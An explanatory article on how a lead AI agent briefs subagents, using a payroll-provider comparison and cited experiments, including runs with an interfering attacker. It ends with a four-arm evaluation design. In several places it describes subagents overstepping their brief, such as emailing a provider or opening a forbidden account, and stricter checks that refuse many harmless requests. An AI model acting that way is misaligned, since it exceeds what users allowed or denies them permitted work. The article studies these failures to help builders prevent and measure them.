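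Chen and colleagues tested this on artificial tasks in which agents chose whole-number values for a group of settings. With the small model Qwen3-8B and an attacker interfering, signed lists reduced the share of decisions that broke a requirement from 69.4% to 9.0%. The program caught 78.7% of the bad decisions, while a language model checking the same runs caught 59.0%.

The benefit was less clear in tests without an attacker, which are closer to the payroll case. With gpt-oss-20b, 11.1% of decisions broke a requirement when the lead agent used a signed list, compared with 2.8% when it filled in a structured form. With gemma-4-12b, the figures were 16.7% and 8.3%. The researchers didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant. Across all conditions, gpt-oss-20b reached an acceptable decision 28.7 percentage points less often with signed lists.

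With Qwen3-8B, the remaining violations disappeared when the researchers supplied a correct list, so the errors came from the lead agent's selection. The program can confirm that a quotation is genuine but not that the list is complete or current. In the payroll task, it would accept "Compare the three payroll providers" even though the user later dropped one. Chen and colleagues tried a stricter set of checks, including one for completeness. These checks blocked the bad decisions caused by one type of attack, but also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b.

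Selecting quotations from a 44-word request saves almost nothing and adds a risk of leaving out a condition. It makes more sense when the request fills several pages, or as an extra check on the result. Even then, some conditions are hard to turn into a test. For example, no program can determine whether a contract is "clearly better" until someone decides how much cheaper or more flexible it has to be.

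### Passing files instead of summaries

UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides, advises students to "Pass artifacts, not retellings". An artifact here is a file that outlasts the conversation, such as a research report, a list of code changes or a set of test results. The slides warn that repeated summaries first lose qualifications, open questions and links to sources. If each agent reads the original file, no agent in between can drop these details.

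In the payroll task, the software could save the user's messages in one file, and each subagent could save its findings and sources in its own file. An agent writing the final comparison would then read both research files instead of the lead agent's summary of them. A file also suits technical details that must stay exact. Srivastava and colleagues plan to use one to pass on the field name that lead agents lost in AppSci-Bench.

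A file can be incomplete or wrong, so UT Austin's slides recommend adding a *receipt* that a program can read. It records whether the work is complete, what the agent concluded, the evidence, the commands it ran, any open questions and the location of the file. If the receipt for provider A's report listed no evidence for where the provider stores data, a program could reject the report before another agent used tokens to read it. But the program couldn't check whether the cited page supported the claim. The slides present receipts as good practice and report no measurements.

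Each file should also be assigned to one subagent. If the subagents for providers A and C both edited the same file, one could overwrite the other's work. The lead agent in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* avoids some of these problems by choosing which files each subagent works on and supplying background notes as read-only. The user's request should be read-only too, so that no subagent can revise it to match its own work.

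### Letting the subagent ask

Even a careful starting input will sometimes be incomplete. For example, Provider A might store payroll data in Ireland but let support staff in the United States view it. The user's rule doesn't settle whether that counts as staying in the EU, and the subagent can't find the answer on the provider's website.

In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), subagents can pause and ask the lead agent for changes. A subagent reports its progress, what it needs and the evidence for the problem. The lead agent can then revise the assignment, add context or tools, extend the budget, or stop the subagent. If the subagent continues, it keeps its earlier work. In tests of research, digital assistance and software engineering, the system completed on average 9.1% more tasks, in relative terms, than the strongest alternative. This improvement reflects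 all the changes a lead agent could make, so it doesn't show how much the subagents gained from answers to questions about the user's wishes.

In a simpler design, the subagent stops and returns to the main agent. In *RobotUse* (2026), the main agent passes the subagent a subgoal, its constraints and the relevant context. The subagent returns when it has finished or can't make progress without reconsidering the subgoal or the constraints, and it reports any unresolved issues.

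In the payroll example, the lead agent doesn't know the answer either, so it should ask the user. Guessing would replace the subagent's uncertainty with an unsupported assumption. A subagent also has to notice a problem before it can ask about it. If the brief had asked only for a provider suitable for "a small European company", the subagent would have had no reason to ask about American support staff. It would be more likely to notice the question if it had the user's messages.

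These questions can also help the builder. Feng and colleagues use subagents' requests to identify earlier delegation decisions that the lead agent could have made better, and they don't count a decision as a mistake if the user changed the task later. A builder who reads similar requests would learn which details the briefs keep leaving out.

### Which starting input suits which job

The subagent's job should determine which of these methods to use. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each job, though most of these choices rest on builders' experience and indirect evidence.

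| Subagent's job | Starting input |
|---|---|
| One specialist carries out the whole request | The user's messages, plus any references the lead agent has to resolve |
| Several subagents research in parallel | The user's messages and a separate brief for each subagent |
| Several subagents write in parallel | The user's messages, separate briefs, a file of shared decisions and separate files to edit |
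| A reviewer checks finished work | The work alone at first, then the user's messages |
| An adviser helps with unfinished work | The full history and a broad question |

When subagents research similar items, the lead agent can write one brief as a template and change only the item's name. Under the published rules in *MS-Eval*, the lead agent has a special tool for this case and should make separate calls when the subagents have different roles. The briefs for providers A and C could share a template like the one in Codex.

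Parallel writing is the hardest case because the parts can clash, as in Yan's Flappy Bird example. Before starting the subagents, the lead agent should record in the shared file any choices that affect more than one part, such as a program's data format. Separate files prevent subagents from overwriting each other's work, but the parts may still not fit together. If the lead agent can't settle the shared choices in advance, it is safer to have one agent do all the writing.

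A reviewer needs two passes. In the first, it looks only at the work, where it can find bugs and wrong totals. In Song's experiment, there was no sign that adding the original prompt helped with such errors. In the second pass, it reads the user's messages, because otherwise it can't tell, for example, that a payroll comparison should have excluded provider B. Saving the messages for the second pass keeps them from influencing the first.

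UT Austin suggests using a reviewer when the chance of finding a problem that the first agent missed, multiplied by the cost of missing it, is greater than the cost of the review. For example, a $1 review is worthwhile if it catches a $500 error more than once in 500 reviews. A second agent that reads the same history and repeats the same work is unlikely to find anything new.

### A test with four arms

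Builders can find out which starting input works best for their own product by running the same tasks in four ways:

- The subagents receive only the lead agent's briefs.
- The subagents receive the same briefs and the user's messages.
- The subagents are forks with the lead agent's full history and a short assignment.
- A single agent does all the work without subagents.

The tester should let the lead agent work until it is ready to delegate, save its state, and start all four arms from that point. Otherwise, the lead agent might divide the task well in one arm and badly in another, and the tester would wrongly attribute the difference to the starting input. All four arms should use the same model and tools.

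The first two arms should also use identical briefs, so that any consistent difference comes from the user's messages. A lead agent might write shorter briefs if told that the subagents will also receive the user's messages. Shorter briefs could save tokens or lose useful detail. The tester could study this separately once the effect of the messages is clear.

Comparing delegation with a single agent shows whether delegating was worthwhile, but a fair comparison needs similar budgets. Stojanovska and colleagues compared a single agent with two forms of delegation on the same questions, but gave every subagent its own allowance. For a question about four items, the single agent could make 8 searches and open 12 pages, while the subagents could together make 16 searches and open 24 pages. Delegation still did worse on average for recent facts, so the extra allowance can't explain that result,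 although it could have explained a better one.

Some tasks should be easy to brief, and others should be like the payroll request, with prohibitions, exceptions, corrections and references to earlier messages. Xu and colleagues' tasks are a useful model because each specifies the steps the agents must complete and the actions they must not take, so a program can check both.

#### What to measure

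*Success* is whether the final result does what the user asked. Anthropic recommends judging the end state instead of requiring particular steps, because agents can reach the same result in different ways. The grader, whether a person or a model, shouldn't be told which arm produced each result.

*Broken constraints* need a separate count, because an agent could break one by emailing a provider and still produce a good comparison. For each of the user's constraints, the tester should record whether it was in the brief and whether the subagent followed it. This separates constraints that the lead agent left out from those that the subagent ignored. It also reveals what Xu and colleagues call near misses, where a constraint was lost but no violation followed. A different model or another run could turn these into violations.

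To measure *duplicated work*, the tester can count pages that more than one subagent opened and repeated searches for the same information. Stojanovska and colleagues had a model judge whether consecutive searches were equivalent, after comparing its judgments with those of three people. The model classified 7% of consecutive search pairs as repeats for single agents and 11% under delegation. The payroll test would also need to compare searches made by different subagents.

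*Out-of-scope actions* range from harmless to serious. A subagent assigned to provider A might open provider C's price list, which wastes tokens, or it might open an account with provider A, which the brief forbids. The tester should count harmless and serious actions separately, since an average would hide the serious ones.

A test should measure how long the user waits and how many tokens all the agents use, with cached input counted separately. It should also count work that the lead agent repeats after a bad report.

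#### How many tasks the test needs

Each task runs in every arm, so the tester can compare two arms task by task. Tasks on which both succeed or both fail don't help to decide which is better. Let *b* be the share of tasks on which only the first arm succeeds, and *c* the share on which only the second does. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is approximately

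n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)².

Suppose that on 15% of tasks only the subagents with the user's messages succeed, and on 5% only those without them succeed. The messages then raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, and the test needs about 155 tasks.

Anthropic advises developers to start with a much smaller set. It began with about 20 queries because early changes to an agent can have large effects, such as raising success from 30% to 80%. The formula supports this advice for effects that large. If 55% of tasks succeed only in one arm and 5% only in the other, about 17 tasks are enough, although the approximation is rough for such small samples.

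A test with twenty tasks can't reliably detect a 10-point improvement. The two arms would probably differ on only about four tasks, with the better arm winning three and losing one. Even if the same arm won all four, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about one time in eight.

Stojanovska and colleagues' results for recent books came from 20 questions with five books each. Forced delegation lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 31 points, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 9 points, but its intervals overlapped considerably, so the smaller drop could more easily have been chance.

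Comparing the combined input with each of the other three arms gives three chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the number of tasks needed from 155 to about 207. Agents also vary from run to run, so repeating each task gives a more reliable score, but the repeats don't count as additional tasks.

Starting with 20 tasks and reading the transcripts makes sense because the builder can fix problems before paying for a larger test. The transcripts may show, for example, that subagents keep researching all three providers or that the lead agent misinterprets "the second one".

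Even the larger test could miss a worthwhile benefit. At the prices used earlier, forwarding the payroll request pays for itself if it prevents repeated work for about one subagent in 170. Detecting an effect that small would take about 1,300 subagent assignments, each run with and without the messages, even if the messages never caused a failure. If the builder finds no difference across 155 tasks, that rules out a large effect on success, but not a smaller one that would still justify 150 extra tokens.
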